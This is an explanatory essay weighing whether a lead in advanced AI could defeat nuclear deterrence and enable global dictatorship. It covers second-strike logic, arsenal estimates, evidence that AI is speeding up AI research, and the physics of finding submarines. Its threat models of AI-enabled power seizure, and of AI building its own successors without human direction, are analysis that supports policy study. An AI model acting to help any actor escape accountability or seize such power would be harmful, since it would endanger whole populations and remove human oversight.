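# Advanced AI, nuclear deterrence and the risk of dictatorship

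## What is being claimed, and how does nuclear deterrence work?

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack, or some other hostile act, by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons. Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that the prospect of devastating retaliation has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s. This threat also limits what a strong state can demand of a weaker nuclear-armed state.

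Some AI developers and strategists argue that a large enough lead in AI could remove that limit, and that AI could let a few people govern without the soldiers, police and officials rulers have always depended on. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI developer, combined these claims in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) and wrote that the result could be a "global totalitarian dictatorship". His argument is about "powerful AI", which he defines as a system that is more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such systems might be one to two years away, or considerably further off.

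### The argument in five steps

The full argument is a chain.

1. One actor (a government, a faction inside one, or a company) gains a large lead in powerful AI.
2. The lead lets that actor defeat its rivals' nuclear weapons, or get what it wants without provoking their use.
3. The actor is willing to use the advantage.
4. The actor answers to nobody, either from the start or because its new power frees it from courts, parliaments, armies and voters.
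5. Its rule lasts, because neither its subjects nor outsiders can overthrow it.

The five steps are less likely to hold together than any one of them is alone. Suppose each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held. All five would then hold about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 per cent is invented, but the example shows how someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion. However, the steps are not independent, and this could make the later ones more likely once the earlier ones hold. The same AI lead that overcame a foreign arsenal might also leave a ruler's own population helpless.

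The outcome also depends on which step in the chain fails. If an actor dominates its rivals but still answers to voters, the result is hegemony rather than dictatorship. Amodei favours something close to this. He wants the United States and its democratic allies to achieve predominance in powerful AI so that they can contain autocracies. If no country can overcome another's deterrent, there may be no world ruler, but individual countries can still become dictatorships. Amodei compares that world to the rival autocratic blocs of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, each too strong for the others to conquer and each secure against its own people. The nuclear question therefore bears mainly on how far a dictatorship could spread, since a ruler who wants only his own country may never need to overcome a foreign deterrent.

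Among the possible actors, Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, followed in order by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states that host large datacentres, and his own industry, AI companies.

### Three meanings of "obsolete"

People who say that AI could make nuclear weapons obsolete may have quite different things in mind.

They may mean that an attacker could destroy the weapons. Amodei suggests that powerful AI might devise ways to detect and strike nuclear submarines, which are the hardest part of an arsenal to find.

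They may mean that an attacker could block the weapons, so that the missiles survive but never launch or never reach their targets. Interceptors could shoot them down, or a cyberattack could cut the links that carry the order to fire. Amodei's other examples also belong in this category: influence operations against the people who run nuclear forces, and cyberattacks on the satellites that detect launches.

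Or they may mean that the weapons would still work but no longer deter the threats that matter. Amodei raises the possibility that surveillance and propaganda alone could take over a country, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense. He also doubts whether a state would use nuclear weapons against an invading drone swarm, which might fall somewhere between a conventional attack and a nuclear one. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe a less extreme case, in which one state has a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That state could win one proxy war after another while taking care never to invade a nuclear power. The loser of the AI race would keep its territory but lose much of its influence abroad.

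Each of these claims needs its own evidence. Whether an attacker could destroy an arsenal depends a good deal on the physics of the sea and the quality of sensors. Whether an attacker could block one depends on interceptors and network security, and whether an attacker could bypass one depends on what a government would risk nuclear war to protect.

### How a second strike deters

Nuclear deterrence requires a second-strike capability, which is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. A country can have this with fewer warheads than its enemy, as long as enough of them would survive the attack. When two rivals both have a second-strike capability, a first strike by either would be suicidal. This situation is called mutual assured destruction.

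A disarming first strike would end that condition. This is a surprise attack that destroys an enemy's entire arsenal, and it is the extreme form of counterforce, which means targeting nuclear weapons and their command systems instead of cities. Military planners have considered such attacks for decades because, as Pimpale notes, a successful one could start and finish a great-power war within hours. To rule it out, a state has to protect both its weapons and its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 consists of the sensors, command posts and links the state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send the order.

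Once both sides can retaliate with nuclear weapons, neither can win by fighting to the end, and a stronger army is much less useful in bargaining. Thomas Schelling and Robert Jervis, both theorists of nuclear strategy, held that resolve then matters more than the balance of forces. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, summarised their view in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI risk. He said the side that cares more about the outcome and will run a higher risk of escalation tends to win a crisis. He gave the example of the United States, which has an economy about 15 times larger than Russia's and far superior conventional forces, but can push Russia only so far on matters that Russia considers vital.

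Suppose a state would lose *V* by giving way in a crisis and *L* in a nuclear war, and that standing firm carries a probability *p* of such a war. If the rival backs down whenever war does not follow, the expected loss from standing firm is *pL*, so standing firm is the better choice only if *p* is less than *V/L*. Extra warheads hardly change this calculation, because *L* is already enormous for anyone who faces a secure second strike. The stakes, *V*, do differ between rivals. A government defending its territory or its own survival can tolerate far more risk than a rival pressing for a gain, which limits coercion between nuclear powers.

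To undermine deterrence, AI would have to change a term in this calculation. A capability that destroyed or blocked the other side's retaliation would reduce the attacker's *L*, so the attacker could accept risks that are unthinkable today. Bypassing deterrence lowers the defender's *V* instead. If each act of pressure does the defender little harm, the defender's threat to start a nuclear war over that act is hard to believe. For example, Goldstein and Salib argue that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine because the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States.

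### What states have, and how they protect it

The world had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Some 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert. The total has fallen from a peak of roughly 70,300 in 1986 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*), but the number of usable warheads is rising again.

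All of these numbers are estimates, and they have become harder to check because New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The United States and Russia used to declare their deployed strategic forces under that treaty.

| State | Military stockpile | Deployed warheads | Intercontinental missile launchers on land | Missile submarines | Bombers and other strategic aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
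| Russia | 4,400 | 1,796 | 324 | 13 | 60 |
| United States | 3,700 | 1,770 | 400 | 14 | 65 |
| China | 620 | about 34 | 475 | 6 | 20 |
| France | 290 | 280 | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 120 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

*Estimates for January 2026 from Kristensen and Korda. The Chinese launcher figure is the sum of their entries for intercontinental types and leaves out 300 shorter-range DF-26 launchers.*

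India has about 190 warheads, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60.

The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across land, sea and air, known as the triad, so that no single method of attack can reach them all. Its land-based missiles sit in hardened silos, which cannot move. More than half of its deployed warheads, about 970, are on submarines, which sail straight from the American coasts into open ocean. The country has no nuclear missiles on trucks because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would not accept them being driven past their homes.

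Russia has a triad too, but part of its land force moves by road. A launcher that can drive away and hide under a bridge or in a tunnel is harder to find than a silo. Russian and Chinese submarines generally stay nearer to home, where their own navies can guard them.

China has long relied on a small, well-hidden nuclear force, with warheads stored apart from their missiles, but this is changing. It has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields, according to the US Defense Department, and its submarines are now on near-continuous patrol. It is also building an early-warning system. The Defense Department believes that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. This would let China launch on warning, meaning it could fire when its sensors indicated an incoming attack, before any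 warhead landed. Launching on warning keeps missiles from being destroyed in their silos, but it requires trusting the sensors. China still maintains that it would never use nuclear weapons first.

Britain relies only on submarines for nuclear deterrence. It has four, and one is always at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. If an enemy could find that submarine and destroy it along with the others in port, Britain would have no nuclear weapons left to retaliate with.

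### Where the claim came from

The worry that technology might undo mutual assured destruction predates the current debate about AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars of the nuclear era warned in 2006 that the age of mutual assured destruction was ending.

The argument about AI has a separate origin. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. He was mainly concerned with whoever first built a machine far beyond human ability, and nuclear forces were a side issue. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, warned in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI could weaken deterrence by making nuclear forces easier to track, and that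 the mere belief that it had done so might be dangerous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a much bolder claim in "Situational Awareness" (2024). On Goldstein and Salib's account, he expects superintelligent systems to locate an adversary's nuclear weapons with improved sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib are undecided. They point out that nuclear weapons are simple, dispersed and not networked, and they caution against assuming that AI has no limits. They mainly argue that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, and that if AGI breaks deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

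Deterrence has also served as a model for managing the AI race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal to deter any state from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to attack AI infrastructure.

Amodei's essay followed in January 2026. He accepts that the deterrent may hold but argues that the stakes are too high to count on it. Pimpale wrote in June that a large AI lead could change the logic of mutual destruction. According to Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي*, the New York Times reviewed more than a hundred Chinese studies and found warnings that American AI could help to find, track and destroy China's missiles before Beijing could respond.

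The most developed reply is "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), by Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security. They accept that a state able to cancel its rivals' deterrents could threaten and dominate them, but doubt that AI will easily provide that ability. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state could gain it in broadly three ways. It could destroy a rival's entire arsenal in a single strike, which means locating every submarine and mobile launcher. It could disable the rival's NC3, so that the order to retaliate never arrived. Or it could build missile defences good enough that the rival could no longer credibly threaten retaliation.

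One of these routes destroys the weapons and two block them. None covers Amodei's suggestion that a state leading in AI might win without provoking a nuclear response, although Lalwani and Winter-Levy do treat whether a nuclear advantage would turn into political dominance as a separate question. Their scepticism depends on rivals having time to adapt, and Lalwani concedes that a very fast takeoff, with AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, could change the calculation.

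An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point draws on history to reach a similar view. States have hidden their own nuclear forces and hunted for each other's since the start of the nuclear age, and the essay predicts that AI will speed up both without ending deterrence.

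## Could a lead in AI become a military lead that rivals cannot match?

Nuclear-armed states can protect their arsenals from a new threat if they have enough time to respond. A leader in powerful AI might not give them that time, for two main reasons. Its lead could keep growing, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. AI could also make satellites, missiles and interceptors so cheap for the leader that a rival could not afford to keep up.

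### How a lead could run away

Amodei thinks that countermeasures, such as using drones to fight drones and improving cyberdefence to keep up with cyberattack, will work only for a state that has comparably powerful AI of its own. A rival would therefore have to stay close behind the leader, but he worries that the leader could pull away by using its current models to design the next ones. In January 2026 he wrote that this loop had already begun at Anthropic, where AI was writing much of the code. He thought AI might be building its own successors without human help within one or two years.

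Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. It can widen a lead in capability even if the lead in time stays the same. If one country follows the same path as another but six months behind, then at the recent rate of progress it lacks half a year's worth of improvements. Once AI has doubled the pace in both countries, the follower is still six months behind, but it lacks improvements that would have taken a year at the earlier rate. In general, if capability *C* grows at a rate *f(C)* that depends only on the capability already reached, a follower with a short, constant lag τ trails by about *f(C)* × τ, so the gap in capability grows as *f* does.

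The lag itself can grow only if the leader has an advantage that the follower cannot copy. Amodei suggests that computer chips are such an advantage. He estimates that China is several years behind the United States in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years, so he opposes selling China chips, chip-making tools or datacentres. Secret research methods could have a similar effect while they stayed secret.

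Open-source models also help the follower keep up. Three researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, point out that these models are not far behind those of the leading companies and that the United States cannot control what other countries release (Generous, Cook and Pruet, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, 2025). A state that can download a nearly current model will not fall far behind in software, but it still needs the chips to run that model at scale.

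### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed outside study of the loop is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a California non-profit that tests AI models. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

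The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

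METR guesses that about 80 per cent of this improvement comes from AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Anthropic's researchers still use the models mainly as assistants. METR also warns that the index covers tasks with easily checked answers, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It gave little weight to informal polls in which employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding. Outsiders cannot check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

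Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have also been rising. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, notes that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety document released with the model, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR reported. The card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure might be higher. These estimates all come from within Anthropic, so they do not independently confirm each other.

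OpenAI's data show that its AI research still depends heavily on people. *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that serves finished models to users. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's researchers mostly credited humans with the key ideas behind its recent models. On OpenAI's internal version of the index Epoch uses, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's estimate of 14 points a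 year since late 2024. The periods and methods differ, but the comparison does not suggest that the pace of progress has doubled.

METR's better-known measure, the 50 per cent time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. It doubled about every seven months on METR's original chart, from March 2025, and has doubled about every four months among more recent models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that equal steps on the chart can represent very different amounts of progress. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

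METR extended the test in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The gains continued on tasks that a computer can check. Models did worse on work that required judgement, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. This matters for the runaway argument because choosing what to research next also requires judgement. If people must keep making those choices, they will limit how fast AI can speed up its own development.

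### From company leads to national leads

Figures like these show how fast a company is moving compared with its own past, not how far one country is ahead of another. Amodei still treats China as a contender, ranking it second only to the United States in AI capabilities and considering it the country most likely to overtake the United States.

Public models can also understate a developer's position. The models speeding up Anthropic's own development are unreleased, and the company finished training three of them between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A foreign government that compared only public models would underestimate Anthropic's position. It might also underestimate a Chinese developer with unreleased models.

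A company's lead in AI does not automatically give its country's armed forces a lead. Generous and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that American defence organisations had little ability to use the most powerful models for many of their most important needs. They blamed a shortage of computing infrastructure and slow policy and procurement. In China, by contrast, they saw AI companies and the military already working closely together. An American company could therefore be a year ahead of its Chinese competitors while the Pentagon was level with the Chinese military, or even behind it, in using AI.

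### Would AI make weapons ten times cheaper?

Pimpale bases his argument on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each additional unit of spending by the other. In his example, a country can build one more nuclear missile for $1 million, and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. Missile defence is then a losing strategy, because the defender must spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on missiles. If the interceptor costs only $100,000, the defender needs to spend just ten cents per dollar. Pimpale thinks the country leading in AI could achieve this by automating design, systems integration and production work while its rival's costs stayed the same.

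In the example, the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, which is a bigger saving than he predicts. He forecasts that AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A rich country could then hope to outspend a poorer one, which it cannot when an interceptor costs ten times as much as a missile, but it would not have the overwhelming advantage in the example.

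To show that large savings are possible, Pimpale looks at the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace.

| Type of cost | Share of spending at the two companies | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 28–48% | Mostly engineers' pay and analysis, plus propellant, test facilities and hardware |
| Selling, general and administrative | 21–22% | Finance, legal work, contracts, compliance and business development |
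| Cost of revenues | 31–51% | Technicians' labour, production and test engineering, materials and components |

*Shares from Pimpale.*

Even if AI did all the work in the top two rows for free, the companies would still have to pay the cost of revenues. One company's total costs would fall by a factor of about 2 (1 ÷ 0.51) and the other's by about 3.2 (1 ÷ 0.31). A $10 million interceptor would then cost between $3 million and $5 million, several times as much as the missile. To cut total costs tenfold, the cost of revenues would also have to fall by 68 to 80 per cent. That would be possible only if materials, energy, factory space and manual work made up no more than about a fifth to a third of today's cost of revenues, or became cheaper too.

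Pimpale reasonably replies that the price of a component includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for testing and research, which the maker has to recover from a small number of sales. AI could lower such costs at every supplier. He expects even larger savings in defence, where companies spend heavily on paperwork and can hire only people with security clearances. An AI system would need clearance only once, and companies could then run as many copies as the work required.

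This makes a tenfold saving believable for specialised electronics, but less so for rocket motors, propellant and launches, especially as Pimpale's forecast does not rely on progress in robotics. He also cites a study that places aerospace manufacturing in the 70th percentile of industries for exposure to AI, but exposure does not measure how much money a company would save.

The size of the order also affects how much AI could save. A company that builds only a few rockets must spread its research costs over those few. If a country ordered tens of thousands of interceptors, the design cost of each would be so small that most of the bill would be for factories, materials and launches, the costs AI does least to reduce. Mass production would lower the price of each interceptor even without AI, but it would do the same for a rival's missiles and decoys. The rival's costs would also fall if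 it could automate its own engineering with models a year or two behind the leader's. Overall, the figures support a twofold or threefold cut in costs better than a tenfold one.

AI may lower the cost of discovery much more than the cost of hardware. Generous and colleagues imagine six mathematicians looking for a way to break a code. Each earns $20,000 a month, and together they produce perhaps one promising idea a year, so each idea costs around a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. This works only where checking an answer is cheap, in tasks such as code-breaking, designing explosive charges and finding new ways to identify undersea vehicles. A state could therefore find a new way to detect submarines long before it could afford to build the sensors.

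### The race between fielding and adapting

A cheaper weapon does not create a military lead if the rival can counter it by the time it enters service. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the outcome is likely to depend on how fast AI progress turns into an advantage and how fast the threatened state adapts. If the advantage arrives first, the state faces a window of vulnerability, during which the new capability threatens its arsenal and it has not yet adapted.

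Suppose the leader starts work on a capability at time zero and takes time *F* to field it. Its rival starts to respond at time *D*, and the response takes time *A*. The window then lasts for *D* + *A* − *F*, and there is no window if this is zero or less.

Major weapons make *A* very long. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which is meant to carry American nuclear missiles until late this century, began in 2020. When Generous and colleagues wrote, it was due to be completed in 2031. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. Planners therefore have to guess what technology a new weapon will face decades from now, and AI could make those guesses badly wrong. The Los Alamos researchers give the example of predicting protein structures, where accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14 to 32 per cent between 1994 and 2016. At that rate, scientists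 would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, reached within a few years. If an enemy discovered a comparable shortcut for finding submarines, the United States could not replace its fleet in time.

However, a threatened state does not always need a new fleet. Lalwani and Winter-Levy point out that it can cover roads with netting, build decoy launchers or make its real ones drive faster. A determined government could probably take these measures in months, without advanced AI. Generous and colleagues suggest keeping many different kinds of weapon ready, so that no single discovery would defeat them all. They admit that this could start an arms race.

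The leading country would also be slow to turn better AI into military power. The United States, the country most often cast as the leader in these scenarios, is building the Columbia class, and better software alone will not make its shipyards work much faster. The first American satellite in the radar network that Pimpale considers useful for tracking submarines will not be in orbit until 2028. After the equipment is built, the armed forces have to test it, change their doctrine and train people to use it. Winter-Levy expects this to take much longer than the technical breakthrough, particularly for a disarming first strike, in which thousands of steps would all have to go right.

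A long construction time reduces the value of a short lead in AI. If the leader needs eight years to build a system, and a rival that gets equally good AI a year later needs eight years to build the answer, the window lasts one year. The window gets longer if the leader's AI shortens *F* and the rival has no similar help with *A*. Pimpale's argument therefore depends heavily on the runaway lead, because his cheap interceptors threaten a rival only if the gap in AI stays wide for as long as it takes to build them.

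A military advantage can last for years and still be too small for an attacker to use. From the 1960s to the 1980s, for example, the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than people commonly recognise. Geography helped, and the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. But Winter-Levy says the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal in one strike.

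### Hidden software and visible hardware

How soon a rival responds depends on what it can see. New satellites, interceptors and underwater sensors leave physical evidence that other governments can observe. If a rival notices a satellite network one year into an eight-year project and needs five years to prepare, it will be ready two years before the network is complete.

States already collect more satellite images and intercepted signals than their analysts can study. If AI suddenly became much better at finding missile launchers in that material, Winter-Levy notes, other countries might not know that anything had changed. Suppose the leader starts using such a system six months from now, and its rival learns of it two years from now and needs another year to deploy decoys. The leader's advantage would last two and a half years. These durations are invented, but they show why a modest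 improvement in analysis could be more dangerous than a giant construction project. The software could still find only what the sensors had recorded.

AI companies already have reasons to hide what gives them an advantage. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could show others how to go faster. Governments would have even stronger reasons for secrecy. In 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but this did little to reassure them because any state that had made one would try to conceal it.

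### The case for slow diffusion

The best reason to expect rivals to have time to respond is that organisations usually take far longer to use a technology well than laboratories take to demonstrate it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds this delay even inside AI companies. He compared OpenAI's data on real research work with forecasts based on METR's chart of the length of tasks AI can complete. At an 80 per cent success rate, that length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than the forecasts implied. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy problems with a clear right answer, while real work is messy.

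If this is true at OpenAI, where staff know the models well and can use them freely, it should be even more true of a navy or a missile factory. Military work involves secret data, old equipment and mistakes that cannot be undone. On this view, *F* will remain a matter of years for anything that threatens a nuclear arsenal, which gives a rival time to notice and respond.

But slow diffusion does not protect a rival that is also slow to adapt. The bureaucratic habits that delay the leader could also stop a rival from moving its launchers or fixing its networks, and Winter-Levy accepts that governments can fail to adapt for political reasons. OpenAI's figures can also be read as less reassuring, because its agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months. OpenAI cautions, however, that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

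A very fast takeoff, over weeks or months, would test the argument most severely. Lalwani thinks governments should prepare for one even if they consider it unlikely. Winter-Levy expects some technical limits to hold even then, because AI cannot escape the laws of physics. He thinks the political and institutional limits would last even longer, but that it is impossible to know how much longer.

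## Could AI find and destroy hidden or protected nuclear weapons?

A state can protect its nuclear weapons by hiding them, as with submarines and mobile launchers, or by hardening them, as with silos. An attacker who finds a submarine or mobile launcher can destroy it easily. Attackers already know where silos are, so they need accurate warheads rather than better detection. AI therefore matters most for submarines and mobile launchers, where the attacker has to pick out a faint signal from a great deal of data.

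### Why seawater hides a submarine

Radar is poorly suited to finding submerged submarines because it relies on echoes of radio waves, which seawater absorbs. This absorption also makes it hard for navies to contact their own submarines. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, a longer version of his argument, explains that a submarine must come within tens of metres of the surface to receive very low frequency radio. Extremely low frequencies reach deeper, but they carry so little information that a launch order would take hours to send. Russia and China use them only to call a submarine up to shallower water. Radar works at far higher frequencies, which water absorbs even more strongly.

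Sound travels much farther through water than light or radio waves do, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar listens for the noise of machinery and propellers, while active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. Modern submarines are so quiet that two of them, Britain's HMS Vanguard and France's Le Triomphant, collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), Tom Stefanick, a researcher at the US think tank the Brookings Institution, assesses the distance at which each kind of sensor can detect a submarine.

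| Sensor | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sonar towed behind a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Large passive array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |
| Active sonar in the Yellow Sea | 3.5–5 km, sometimes more | similar |
| Magnetic sensor | about 1 km | about 1 km |
| Electric-field sensor | tens of metres | tens of metres |

*Ranges from Stefanick, who gives separate figures for slow and fast submarines only for passive sonar.*

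The passive sonar figures come from a Chinese naval study of how well American equipment could detect submarines near the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometre-wide gap between Japanese islands linking the East China Sea to the Pacific. Missile submarines move slowly on patrol, so the shorter ranges matter most.

The ranges vary so widely because conditions at sea vary. Background noise in the deep South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. In the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol, noise has been rising by about 10 decibels a decade, a tenfold increase in intensity. Finabel (2026), an organisation of European armies, adds that passive sonar cannot reliably distinguish missile submarines from non-nuclear ones, so a navy that hears a submarine may not know which kind it has found.

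Active sonar can find a silent submarine, but the submarine can usually hear the pulse from much farther away than the hunter can detect the echo. The submarine can then move away, and the pulse also reveals the hunter's position.

Magnetic sensors can detect a submarine because its steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion weakens with the cube of distance, so a sensor that works at 1 kilometre would have to be 216 times as sensitive to work at 6 kilometres. Some people claim that new quantum sensors can work at 6 kilometres. But a more sensitive sensor is also easier to fool, because a decoy needs to produce only a weak magnetic signal. China claims to have developed a quantum sensor that a drone can carry, along with a way to detect the magnetic traces of wakes. 19FortyFive's *China’s Quantum and Kelvin Wake Sensors Could Change Submarine Warfare* describes both as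 emerging and unproven.

### Could satellites see a wake or a hull?

Pimpale expects satellites to get around the limits of sonar in two ways.

The first is synthetic aperture radar, which combines many echoes into a detailed image as the satellite moves. It works at night and through cloud. It cannot penetrate the water, but a moving submarine can disturb the surface above or behind it, and Pimpale is right that radar can detect these wakes in certain conditions. But in a 2017 simulation by Peng Liu and Ya-Qiu Jin, which Stefanick quotes, the chance of detection fell sharply when the submarine was slow or deep, when the wind was strong, or when the radar's distance was large relative to its speed. Missile submarines on patrol travel slowly and deep, and satellites are far away. American and Soviet scientists worked hard on this problem from the 1970s, yet Stefanick finds no evidence that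 a satellite radar could reliably detect a deep, slow submarine without also producing many false alarms.

He thinks radar would find submarines more easily when they move fast in shallow water. An American attack submarine, which hunts other vessels, might have to do this to follow a Chinese missile submarine through the Yellow Sea. Radar on Chinese aircraft or drones could then help protect the missile submarine by detecting the American one.

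The second method is lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light. Pimpale writes that certain frequencies can detect submarines within 200 metres of the surface, which covers typical operating depths, but only in clear weather. CSIS, another US think tank, says a US Navy programme called ALMDS can reach 200 metres. However, ALMDS is a mine-hunting laser carried by a helicopter, so its performance is poor evidence of what a satellite could do from hundreds of kilometres up.

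Light losses in the water alone would make it hard to detect a deep submarine with a laser pulse. Very clear ocean water dims blue-green light by roughly 3 per cent a metre. A pulse travelling to a submarine 200 metres down and back would pass through 400 metres of water, so only about five millionths of the light would return to the surface (0.97⁴⁰⁰), even if the submarine reflected all of it straight back up. In coastal water that dims light by 10 per cent a metre, less than a billionth of a billionth would return.

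Stefanick also works out how powerful the laser would have to be. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 7,000 metres a second. To hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three pulses while passing over it, the satellite would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second. At 1 joule per pulse, this takes 2 kilowatts. Laser weapons start at around 10 kilowatts. But this laser would scan only a single line beneath the satellite. To scan a strip 10 kilometres wide, in lines 100 metres apart, it would need a hundred times as much power, or 200 kilowatts. Cloud would also interrupt the search, since it covers between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait.

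Eli Sanchez, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reached a similar conclusion from his own rough calculations. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he judges that detecting nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs) with lidar or space-based sensors would require advances far beyond what seems plausible in the foreseeable future. Pimpale's claims about wakes and lasers are based on real physical effects, but those effects are very weak for these submarines.

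### The arithmetic of a search

Even a correct sighting soon goes out of date. Suppose a satellite spots a submarine moving at 5 knots (nautical miles an hour) and then loses it. Three hours later, the submarine could be anywhere within 15 nautical miles of where it was seen, an area of about 700 square nautical miles (π × 15²). After 24 hours, the radius is 120 nautical miles and the area is about 45,000 square nautical miles, because the area grows with the square of the time.

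A larger search area also contains more things that look like submarines. If the sensors produced one false contact per 100 square nautical miles, an analyst would have to rule out about 7 after three hours and about 450 after a day.

A search that starts without a sighting is much slower. Stefanick imagines five Russian or Chinese missile submarines, each patrolling its own area of 600,000 square kilometres. The United States knows the boundaries of these areas and sends two attack submarines into each. Each attack submarine travels at 10 kilometres an hour and detects everything within 10 kilometres on either side, so it covers 200 square kilometres an hour. If the missile submarines stayed still, the attack submarines would find all five in 63 days.

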